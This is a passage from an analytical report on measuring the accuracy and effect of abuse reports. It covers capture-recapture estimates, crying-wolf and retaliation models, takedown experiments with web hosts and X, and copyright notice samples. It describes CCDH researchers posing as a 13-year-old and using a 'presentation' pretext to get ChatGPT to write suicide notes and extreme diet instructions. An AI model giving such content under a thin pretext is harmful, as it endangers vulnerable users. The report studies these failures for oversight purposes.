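*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) checked the method against Norwegian records of deaths at work. The labour inspectorate had 171 deaths, the national mortality register had 141, and 98 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers combined four registers, they also found 246 deaths. The agreement is partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265 and all four could have missed some deaths. The researchers could link records by personal identity number. An AI company would have to match a picture link sent by a victim to an account in its logs, and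 every match it missed would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

#### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, the same cases are often easy for everyone to find. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases.

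The invented population below contains 500 violating accounts but produces the same 200, 50 and 40 as before. The two channels are independent within each group, and the decimals are averages.

| | Obvious accounts | Subtle accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Found by the provider | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Found by outsiders | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Found by both | 39.6 | 0.4 | 40 |

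The provider found 80% of the accounts that outsiders reported but only 40% of all violating accounts, because outsiders mostly reported obvious ones. The estimate of 250 is therefore half the true total, and the provider can't detect the error from the three numbers it has.

Sun and colleagues handle this with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they tend to contain the same cases:

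missed by both = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both

In the invented population, the odds ratio is 7.25, and the formula correctly gives 290 missed accounts. An analyst can't calculate the ratio from two lists, but can choose a plausible range. If the ratio is between 1 and 8, the total is between 250 and 530. This range is wide, but it shows the uncertainty that a single figure would hide.

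#### Referrals, false reports and small overlaps

Some accounts may be on the provider's list only because an outsider reported them. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and point out that they provide no information about population size. If 20 of the 40 shared accounts were added to the provider's list this way, the provider found only 180 by itself and the true overlap is 20. The estimate then rises from 250 to 450. A provider therefore needs to record how it first learned of each account.

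A third list does not necessarily solve the problem. Jones and colleagues used three lists of problem drug users in England, which together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If a provider blocks an image before the model produces it, no outsider can report that image, so the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance. Limiting both lists to misuse that left the product would avoid this. False reports also inflate the total. If the outsiders' list contains 50 innocent accounts as well as the 50 real violators, the overlap is still 40, but the estimate doubles from 250 to 500. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of cross-references in a computer-checked proof, shows that when one list is complete and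 correct, false entries on the other multiply the estimate by one divided by the second list's precision.

At the 1% recall in the detection chain, the overlap would also be very small. Suppose outsiders catch 10 of 1,000 cases and the provider catches 300. The expected overlap is three cases, which gives the correct estimate of 1,000, but an overlap of two would give 1,500 and an overlap of four would give 750.

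Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a different problem, counting AI agents' actions that were missing from incomplete logs. The true count was known, and it fell within the estimated 95% range in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. In a separate simulation, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that a third record also could not show. The range then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, but was barely wider than before. An AI provider that estimated missed misuse this way could be similarly wrong without any warning in its results.

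### When silence is expensive

The Bayes calculation treats the share of true reports as fixed, but that share can change with the incentives of the people who report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a high or low signal of suspicion. It can send the government a report, but the report is too brief to convey how suspicious the bank is. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

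The bank will report even a transaction with a low signal if the expected fine for silence is greater than the cost of a report:

b × i × F > c

Here b is the chance that a transaction with a low signal is money laundering, i is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F is the fine, and c is the cost of a report.

Suppose 10% of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. Then 31% of transactions with a high signal are money laundering, compared with 2.7% of those with a low signal. If the government uncovers one unreported case in ten and a report costs $50, the bank is better off reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $18,500. The chance that a reported transaction is money laundering then falls from 31% to 10%, the same as for a transaction chosen at random, so the reports no longer help the government decide what to investigate.

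A very low fine doesn't work either, because the bank has no reason to monitor its customers. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions therefore increase at first and then fall back to their original level, a pattern Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". The model's remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. It also implies, oddly, that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government already investigates those more intensively, which makes the bank more likely to be caught failing to report.

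American data up to 2004 are consistent with the model. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks' reports kept increasing, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, could explain the decline. Evidence from Italy fits the model less well. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

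The model's central assumption, that reporters are penalized for silence, is wrong for most people who might report AI misuse. Victims, journalists and researchers generally face no such penalty, so too few reports is the likelier problem. They can also attach pictures and explain their doubts, and the provider can check its logs. Even AI companies seldom have to report incidents to governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined outside the EU had a binding duty in force for providers to report serious AI incidents.

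The model fits better where companies report child sexual abuse material, because missing any has severe legal and reputational consequences. Stanford researchers had predicted that companies would report too much for this reason, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them after scanning training data, and its reports contained no usable information about an offender or victim.

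Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 all concerned files that matched known abuse images of real victims, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. This was therefore not quite crying wolf in Takáts's sense, because the matches were not doubtful suspicions. The reports had little value because they didn't help anyone find an offender, and the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox made them look like reports of AI-generated images. A precise report can therefore still be useless, and a better form might do more to solve this than a fee per report.

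The Take It Down Act gives platforms a similar one-sided incentive. They have reason to accept doubtful removal requests, just as the bank in Takáts's model has reason to report doubtful transactions, and as a result they remove too much content.

### When a ban exposes the reporter

People may also report too little because they fear retaliation. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may be guilty of it, and a monitor who can report the agent. The principal can't verify the report. The agent can't see the report but can see whether the principal intervenes, and can threaten to punish the monitor for an intervention. If the principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the monitor reported.

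A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a woman would accept a loss of up to 70 to report a man, and she would lose 100 if he retaliated. If the company bans him whenever she reports him and never otherwise, reporting means a loss of 100, so she stays silent. Now suppose the company intervenes in 80% of cases with a report and 20% of cases without one. If he retaliates after every intervention, her expected loss is 20 if she stays silent and 80 if she reports him. Reporting adds only 60, so she does it. The company acts less reliably on each report but gets information it would otherwise never have had. Threatening her also becomes less attractive to the man, since he might have to punish her even though she said nothing.

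A survey experiment supports the idea that cover of this kind encourages people to speak. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes", so no individual "yes" proved that a worker had complained. The researchers could correct the totals for the added answers. Reporting of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% of workers under direct questioning to nearly 7%, and reporting of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% to nearly 6%. But the survey measured how common harassment was, and the method may work less well when a company has to decide whether to punish a particular person.

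Whether the theory applies to AI misuse depends on who reports whom. A security firm that reports a stranger's malware has little to fear if the stranger is banned. The woman in the photograph may have much to fear if the man has shown the picture only to her and loses his account the day after she reports him. Unlike the principal in the model, the provider may be able to verify her report from its logs, but the man could still work out that she made it.

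A provider could hardly ban innocent users at random to protect reporters. Internal monitoring provides some of the same benefit because it also leads to bans without any complaint, so a banned user can't be sure that somebody reported him. The provider could also review the logs of some accounts that nobody has reported, or delay a ban so that it does not immediately follow the complaint, but a delay would give the man more time to make pictures.

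Waiting for several complaints before acting can make the complaints less informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation and a court that adds up accusations to judge whether someone committed at least one offence. When a conviction brings severe punishment, the witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative and offences remain frequent. A provider that permanently closed accounts after a certain number of complaints, without examining the logs, would come close to those conditions. It could avoid them by checking the logs after the first credible complaint and basing any ban on what it found.

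## Experiments: randomised trials and test reports

Outsiders rarely see how a service decides whether to act on a report. Researchers can learn something about this process by sending reports they already know to be true or false and watching what happens. Most of these tests involved web hosts and social networks, but one used OpenAI's reporting form.

### Malware reports to web hosts

Criminals break into ordinary websites and use them to infect visitors' computers. The site's owner or host can remove the malicious files, but they often learn about the infection from an outsider.

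In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether reporting malware gets infected sites cleaned up sooner, using sites that people had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware non-profit, over two months in autumn 2011. One day after a detailed notice, 32% of sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites for which they sent no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as no notice, and a further notice from another source did not speed up cleanup.

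Without the comparison group, the reports would seem to have cleaned up 62% of the sites, but about 45% would have become clean anyway. An AI provider's own figures can mislead in the same way. If a provider bans 62 of every 100 accounts that outsiders report, its internal monitoring might have caught many of them within the same fortnight.

Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, studied whether it matters who sends an abuse notice. They had a private list of websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. Nobody had yet notified the sites' hosts or owners. The researchers randomly assigned 486 sites to four groups. They sent no notices about the 246 sites in one group. For the other 240, they sent both the host and the site's owner a detailed notice from an individual with a Gmail address, Delft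 University of Technology or StopBadware, depending on the group. The notices differed only in the sender's address and the link to a page of clean-up advice. The researchers then checked each site for 16 days.

Asprox changed its methods during the trial, so the researchers analysed the sites from December 2014 separately from those of January and February 2015.

| Sender of the notice | December: sites | December: clean after 16 days | January–February: sites | January–February: clean after 16 days |
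|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Notices clearly helped in both periods. The differences between the three senders were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. In December, StopBadware led the university by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points. The margin was still about 18 points in the larger January and February groups, so the trial could have missed a substantial advantage for a well-known sender.

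Çetin and colleagues leave open the possibility that reputation matters. None of the three email accounts regularly sent such notices, so the hosts had no record of accurate reports to judge them by. In practice, many hosts work with reporters they already trust, and some act on those reporters' notices automatically.

The European Commission has also compared types of sender in tests of how social networks handle hate speech. From 2016, organisations in EU countries reported posts they considered illegal, some through the ordinary forms and others through voluntary flagger schemes, and recorded what the platforms removed. The organisations chose the channel for each report, so any difference in removal rates could reflect differences in the posts as well as the priority platforms gave each channel.

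#### Who received the report, and whether they could check it

In the Asprox trial, clean-up varied widely between hosts. The hosting company InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites in the sample, while OVH cleaned about 21% of its 38. Of the 240 notices to site owners, 173 bounced, mainly because the site had no standard address for abuse reports. Only one notice to a host bounced.

Hosts and owners also cleaned up fewer sites in January and February than in December. By then, Asprox usually showed the malicious page only to people who followed the exact link in a scam email, and everyone else saw an error message. Çetin and colleagues think many hosts could not find the infection. This is plausible, but the criminals had also switched from spreading malware to advertising fraud, which hosts may have considered less urgent. If the researchers are right, an AI company might fail to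 act on the woman's report because it can't find the request behind the picture.

Çetin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Canali and others that measured what hosts do with false reports, which neither trial did. Canali's team set up vulnerable websites, compromised them, and reported them to their hosts 25 days later. About half the hosts took action. The team also sent false reports to 22 hosts, and three of them suspended an account with no real evidence against it.

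The hosts acted on about 50% of true reports and 14% of false ones, which are rough estimates of the two rates in the Bayes formula. A decision to act therefore multiplied the odds that a report was true by about 3.7. In a channel where 5% of reports were true, only about 16% of the reports that these hosts acted on would be true. With so few hosts, however, the rate for false reports could plausibly be from 3% to 35%.

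Notices can also get people to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and notices of this kind are more like flaw reports. In another trial that Çetin and colleagues summarise, Durumeric and others emailed the administrators of servers with Heartbleed, a serious security flaw. Administrators fixed 39.5% of the servers in the notified group and 26.8% in a group not notified at first. Publicity may work too. Tang and others published rankings of the networks that sent the most spam, and spam fell by 15.9% in the group they publicised.

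The reports in all of these tests were easier for the recipient to handle than most reports of AI misuse would be. A web host can easily identify which customer a report concerns, and that customer is usually another victim who wants the malware removed, whereas the owner of a reported AI account is the suspect. An AI provider's response rate could therefore be considerably lower.

### A laboratory game about over-removal

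Hosts face little legal risk from malware reports, but a host that ignores a valid copyright notice can be liable for the infringement. A host that removes lawful material usually faces no penalty. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) reproduced these incentives in a game played by 148 students at Tilburg University.

One student played a host and another played a content creator, though neither knew that the game was about online content. In each round, the host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and half of them did. A maze with a solution stood for content that the host should take down, and one without stood for content that should stay up. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, to reflect the fact that people generally know their own work better than a host does.

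A removal cost the creator 4 tokens. The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the objection had a 25% chance of taking effect. If it did, the host had to either change the decision or lose 1 token. The host risked far more by leaving up content that should have come down. After every five rounds, the host could lose everything earned in those rounds, and each such mistake raised the chance of this by ten percentage points.

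A host who is unsure will therefore usually do better by removing the content. If the host has earned 40 tokens, wrongly leaving one item up costs 4 tokens on average, while wrongly removing one costs at most 1. The creator also loses on average by objecting. An objection costs 2 tokens, and even if the host always gave way, a 25% chance of recovering 4 tokens would be worth only 1.

The students learned this quickly. In the last 15 rounds, hosts got 42% of their decisions wrong, and 72% of those errors were removals of lawful content. These figures imply that hosts removed about 76% of the unlawful content and 60% of the lawful content. About 56% of what they removed was unlawful, compared with 50% if they had removed everything. Hosts made more mistakes in the second half of the game than in the first, and creators objected less often. In the last 15 rounds, only one objection led a host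 to reverse a decision.

#### Adding an outside appeal

Another group of students played the second half of the game with an extra step. If an objection failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens to appeal to an outside body. If the creator won, the host had to restore the content, pay the creator 8 tokens, and pay the body a fee. Objecting and then appealing cost the creator 7 tokens in total, and a successful appeal returned 12, including the 4 lost in the removal. An appeal was therefore worthwhile for a creator who was at least 58% sure of winning, while one with a weak case would expect to lose tokens.

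When creators could appeal, hosts' mistakes were split almost evenly between removing too much and too little. The share of correct final decisions rose, and the players' total earnings did not fall. Most of the improvement came from creators challenging bad decisions. The hosts themselves became more accurate only on the easier mazes, so the threat of an appeal did not help them much when they couldn't tell the right answer.

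The game shows how people respond to a particular set of payments, but not whether real companies face similar ones. Fiala and Husovec also programmed the outside body to make no mistakes, and any real one would make some. The appeal would work less well if the body sometimes upheld bad removals, because creators would need to be surer of their case before paying.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on how often people object. In a survey by Jon Penney, summarised by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. But in a French government survey, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked by a platform had challenged the most recent block. More than half of these challenges succeeded.

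AI providers may not have the same bias towards removal. A provider that bans a paying customer loses revenue, and it may face no legal penalty for leaving the account open, particularly if the law doesn't treat its chatbot as a hosting service. It might then ignore valid reports instead of acting on invalid ones. An appeal that only the accused person can use, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, doesn't correct this. In the laboratory game, creators could also appeal decisions to leave content up, but they soon learned not to challenge decisions that benefited them.

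### Early takedown tests with lawful texts

Researchers were testing real hosts with false copyright complaints long before this game. In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet companies and posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, a famous Dutch writer. The page stated that the work was in the public domain. The group then complained in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven of the ten companies removed or blocked the text, some without telling the account holder, according to Fiala and Husovec.

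A team at Oxford ran a smaller test at about the same time, using a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* of 1859. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the British host removed it without question, while the American host replied that the complainant first had to make the formal statements required by US copyright law. But Erickson and Kretschmer, in a review of research on takedowns, report that hosts removed the material in nearly all cases. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the Oxford result is weak evidence about how often hosts complied.

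Rishabh Dara later sent a series of increasingly unreasonable complaints to online services in India. Some removed content in response to clearly invalid claims, and some also removed content he had not complained about.

These tests showed that a false notice could work, even when a quick look at the page would have shown that the notice was false. They involved few companies, and the Dutch and Oxford tests are more than twenty years old. They also did not measure how many of the notices that hosts ordinarily receive are false.

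### Fake nudes on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of reporting fake nudes to the social network X. They used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the faces did not match anyone real. They then set up ten new accounts and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts, with hashtags common on pornographic posts.

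The researchers waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the pictures itself. All 50 stayed up, which is not surprising, because X allows consensual nudity and nothing in such a picture shows whether the woman agreed to it. The researchers then posed as the women and reported the 25 posts from five accounts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. A week later, they reported the 25 posts from the other five accounts as copyright violations.

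| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as a copyright violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Time to removal | Not removed | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

X's policy prohibited sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted non-consensual images. But X took no action on the nudity reports and did not notify the accounts that had posted the pictures.

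The 25 copyright removals were not independent. All reported copies of each picture disappeared within minutes of each other, so X may have made only five decisions. Even then, a split of five removals out of five against none out of five would happen by chance only about once in 126 tests.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. In 2024, X risked liability if it ignored a copyright notice, but no federal law required it to remove a non-consensual nude image. This explanation fits the behaviour of the students who played hosts, but the experiment does not prove it, because the two sets of reports differed in other ways. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more information after receiving a brief message in an earlier trial. The copyright form asked for a street address and a link to the original picture. The nudity form asked for official identification,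 which an invented woman doesn't have, so those reports may have looked less credible than a real victim's would.

X took down all 25 pictures after copyright complaints from people who did not exist, with addresses the researchers had generated at random. Somebody might have been able to get a lawful picture removed in the same way. The test did not include any lawful pictures of real people, so it can't show how often X would make that mistake.

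Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that copyright notices are also a poor remedy for real victims. One problem is who owns the picture. Another is that X forwards the complaint, including the complainant's name, email address and street address, to the person who posted the picture, so a woman who complains could be telling the man who made the fake where she lives. She would also need to find every copy, because in the researchers' preliminary tests, reporting one post did not lead X to remove an identical picture elsewhere.

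The audit covered one platform over about four weeks. The posts came from new accounts and received about eight views each, so X might respond differently to a picture that thousands of people had seen. All five invented women were young and white, and the researchers did not test whether X treats other victims differently.

#### Since the Take It Down Act

X's incentives changed in May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule took effect. A new version of the test could show whether the rule made reports of non-consensual nudity as effective as copyright notices, but nobody appears to have published one.

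Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found some way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store, although several required the victim to log in. X had added an option that mentioned the Act by name. The article did not test whether anyone acted on reports.

Qiwei Li, who led the audit of X, said in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that the legal pressure could work but that rapid removals might also catch lawful content. A new test would therefore be more useful if it included some false requests, to measure over-removal as well as speed. Even if the pressure worked, victims would still have to search for the pictures, report them, and start again whenever a copy appeared on another site.

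### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for extremely low-calorie diets.

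The next day, the researchers chose the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately through OpenAI's online form for EU users. They selected "Violence and self-harm" as the reason and monitored the girl's email for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports. It did not identify which report it was about, describe any change to the model, or explain what the girl could do next.

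This is poor service for someone who appears to be a child reporting suicide content, but the test measured only replies, not what OpenAI did with the reports. Staff may have read all 20 and passed them to the people who train the model, or nobody may have looked at them. In the Asprox trial, 48% of the contacts that never replied had still cleaned up the infection within 16 days. CCDH could have repeated the prompts a few weeks later to see whether the answers had changed, although the reports might not have caused any change.

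The 20 reports were also not separate tests, because they came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations. OpenAI may have handled them together, as X seems to have done with copies of the same picture, and OpenAI's one reply might have been meant to cover them all.

It is also unclear whether the law required more than this. The researchers reported the answers as harmful rather than illegal, and Article 16 of the Digital Services Act may not cover private chats.

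The most serious limitation for detecting misuse is that CCDH reported answers the chatbot had given to CCDH's own researchers. Nobody else had misused the system, so OpenAI had no offender to identify, and it did not have to trace the answers because they were in CCDH's own account. In the terms used for AI systems, CCDH's reports were closer to flaw reports than to reports of misuse.

A better test of misuse reporting would need two accounts. Researchers could use one to make a picture that breaks the provider's rules but harms nobody, then report the picture from the other without giving the prompt or the first account's name. Because they would control both accounts, they could see whether the provider warned or banned the right one. They would also need a comparison group of accounts that made similar pictures but were not reported. Otherwise, they might attribute a ban to the report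 when internal monitoring caused it.

### Measuring detection with a sample of real misuse

In all of these tests, the researchers knew about the content or infection before they sent the report, so the results cover only the last step of the detection chain. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance of success at that step. On X, the success rate was 0% through one form and 100% through another, but even 100% would raise overall recall in the example to only 2%.

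Measuring the earlier steps requires a sample of real misuse that does not depend on anyone having complained. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected something close to this for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they visited the public page of Grok's replies on X at random times of day and saved the latest conversations, about 2 million in total. They then examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. Using an AI model and human annotators, they estimated that about 3% of these, or about 1,500 conversations, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

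The researchers did not study how many of these images anyone had reported. A follow-up could ask X which of the same 1,500 conversations had received a report, which it had found through its own moderation, and which it had never noticed. The share that received a correct report would be a direct estimate of how much of this misuse outsiders bring to X's attention. The share that X then removed because of those reports would be the recall of the whole process.

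Such an estimate would still have gaps. In 1,436 of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected, the AI model could not retrieve the images, possibly because users had deleted them or X had already taken them down. A study that left these conversations out could miss some of the fastest takedowns and underestimate recall. The method also works only because Grok answers in public. Researchers can't randomly sample other people's private chats, so they would need the provider's logs to study images made there.

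## Samples of copyright notices: how often reports are wrong

Planted reports show how a service responds to a true or false complaint, but measuring how often ordinary complaints are wrong requires a collection of real reports and a way to check each one. Both are available for copyright. Google, Twitter and a few other companies send copies of the takedown notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard that began in 2001 under the name Chilling Effects. Anyone can open a notice, follow its link, and compare the material with the work the sender claims to protect.

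Companies choose whether to contribute notices, so the archive is lopsided. Google had received 99.4% of the notices added over six months in 2013, and it does not submit notices about YouTube. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of copyright notices is therefore about Google's search results.

### The Google Search sample

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests. The sample was drawn from all 288,675 notices in the archive from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of links, and these notices contained about 108 million requests. Nearly all the sampled requests concerned Google's ordinary web search, where a successful request removes a link from the results but leaves the file online.

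Agents acting for copyright owners sent 91.8% of the sampled requests. About 95% of all requests came through Google's Trusted Copyright Removal Program, a voluntary flagger scheme for bulk senders with a record of accurate notices. All the sampled requests appeared to come from software that searches the web for titles and files complaints about what it finds.

Law students at Berkeley examined the requests using a detailed handbook, and the authors spot-checked their decisions. The students compared the copyrighted work with the material at the link. They also looked for missing information, complaints about something other than copyright, and signs of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting or teaching.

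In 4.2% of requests, the material was plainly not the work in question. A music industry group trying to protect the singer Usher reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. An agent for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*. An agent for Microsoft reported page 397 of a site's search results, which listed no Microsoft products but included *Extreme Makeover: Home Edition*, apparently because the search terms included the word "home".

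The students found grounds for doubt in 28.4% of requests, some of which had several problems. The most common problem, in 15.4%, was missing or inadequate information. Usually the link led to a page listing many works, so a reviewer could not tell which one the sender meant. Possible fair use, such as a remix or cover version, was an issue in 7.3%. The students did not fully analyze fair use, so many of these requests may have been valid. Finally, 2.3% raised matters other than copyright, such as trademarks.

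For 26% of requests, the students could not examine the material, often because the page or file was gone. They treated these requests as valid unless something else suggested a problem, so Urban and colleagues think their figures are too low. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, argues that the figures are too high because pirated files disappear quickly, which leaves a disproportionate share of lawful pages by the time somebody checks. Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, did find that a sizeable portion of the websites named in complaints went offline soon afterwards.

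The researchers kept missing pages in the total and counted most of them as valid, so Seng's objection to calculating the error rate only from surviving pages doesn't apply. The share of requests aimed at the wrong work is 4.2% if every missing page was infringing, and about 5.7% if mistakes were as common among the missing pages as among the rest. The figure could be too high for a different reason, because a page of search results may have changed between the complaint and the check.

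### Google Images and one persistent sender

Only 0.03% of the requests concerned Google Images, so the first sample would probably have contained one or none. Urban and colleagues drew a second sample of 1,732 from the roughly 33,000 image requests. Most senders in this sample were individuals and small businesses acting for themselves, and 70.2% of the requests raised doubts.

One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the notices in the sample. She was in a dispute about modelling photographs of herself, and she mostly reported forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. None of her complaints was really about copyright, so the researchers counted them all as questionable. Without her notices, the questionable share falls to 36.8%.

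Both figures are correct. A Google reviewer who opened image requests at random would have found problems in about 70% of them, while the 36.8% is the share of other people's requests that had problems. Even the lower figure depends heavily on a few senders, because Miller and six others accounted for 78.3% of the sample. If one of those six had misunderstood the law, hundreds of requests could have contained the same mistake. The usual margin of error treats each request as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about senders in general.

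The other image senders made different mistakes than the software did. Only 2.9% of their requests had problems with how they identified the works, but 15.1% didn't make a clear copyright claim, 11.6% concerned possible fair use, and 6.1% came from the person in a photograph, who usually doesn't own the copyright. Over half of the possible fair uses were on news sites, where a mistaken removal could hide a news story from people searching for it.

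Miller may well have suffered the harassment she described. Like the woman with the fake nude, she had found a procedure that gets material removed but was designed for a different kind of complaint. Google's forms also had a label for other legal complaints, and about 976,000 of her nearly one million requests across all its services carried that label instead of the copyright one.

### What services and rightsholders said

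Urban and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed senders and recipients of notices, including 29 online services and six high-volume senders (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2019, *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*). Services described a rule of thumb of checking notices from individuals more closely than those from professionals. The two samples give this some support, since 36.8% of the image requests were questionable even without Miller, compared with 28.4% of the search requests. But the difference is modest, and a service that follows the rule too strictly will miss mistakes made by software.

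Services said that they generally removed material when in doubt, as the students playing hosts did in the laboratory, and that users seldom sent counter-notices. Seng's thesis, *An empirical study of DMCA takedown notices*, found only 89 counter-notices in the archive for 2012, or 0.02% of that year's notices. The scarcity of counter-notices is weak evidence that the notices were accurate, because the law does not require a search engine to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link, so many owners never learn that they have something to contest.

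One of the largest senders said its staff review each website before the software starts sending notices about it, then check it again from time to time. Not every firm did this well. MarkMonitor, an enforcement firm that works for many large companies, sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

Acceptance rates don't measure accuracy either. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) reports that Google removed 97.5% of what senders asked it to, while some services that read notices by hand rejected more than half. These smaller services may have received worse notices, or they may have noticed more of the problems. Seng found 169 notices from NBCUniversal, containing 132,299 requests, that named one of its own employees as the copyright owner. Google rejected only 2.4% of the requests. The removals may still have been correct despite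 the wrong name, because the links may have led to pirated NBCUniversal films.

### Why there is no single error rate

This example also shows why it is a mistake to add up every defect and call the total an error rate. The defects have different consequences:

- **Wrong target.** The sender reports material that is not the work in question. If the service acts, it may remove something that has nothing to do with the dispute.
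- **Missing information.** The complaint may be true, but the service can't find the material or check the claim.
- **Wrong legal ground.** The sender uses a copyright form to complain about privacy, defamation or a trademark. The harm may be real, but the procedure does not cover it.
- **Ignored exception.** The sender has found a genuine copy, but the law may allow it, for example as fair use.

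Deliberate false notices can fall into any of these groups, and a sample seldom reveals the sender's motive.

The measured error rate depends just as much on what is counted. Seng used software to examine about three million notices from 2011 to 2015. A notice to Google can contain many complaints, each about one copyrighted work, and each complaint can list many links. Seng found that 5.5% of complaints contained no link, but he counted 9.8% of notices as defective because he considers a whole notice defective if even one of its complaints has no link.

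When a sender puts hundreds of complaints in each notice, the percentage of notices with a flawed complaint can be much higher than the percentage of complaints that are flawed. The Recording Industry Association of America left the links out of 2.3% of its complaints, but 59.4% of its notices contained at least one complaint without links. The association could seem very careful or very careless, depending on which percentage is used.

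Seng suggests that senders may have taken care to delete doubtful links before submitting the notice, leaving the blank complaints behind. He still faults them, since their software could easily delete the complaints as well. But an empty complaint can't get anything removed, so it is a much less serious error than a link to the wrong film.

Seng also counted 2.74 million requests about sites that had closed or stopped sharing files more than 90 days earlier, including Megaupload, which the US government shut down in January 2012. These requests show poor checking, but they make up only about 0.2% of the total and were unlikely to lead to the removal of anything lawful.

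Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter had examined an earlier set of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before automation became widespread. Urban and colleagues' summary of that study says that nearly 10% of the notices failed to meet the legal requirements and 31% raised serious questions about the underlying claim. Seng gives a combined figure of 37%, which is lower than the sum of the two, presumably because some notices had both problems. The older study counted whole notices, and copyright owners themselves had sent nearly all of those about search results, so the similarity between its 37% and the later 28.4% does not show that accuracy barely changed.

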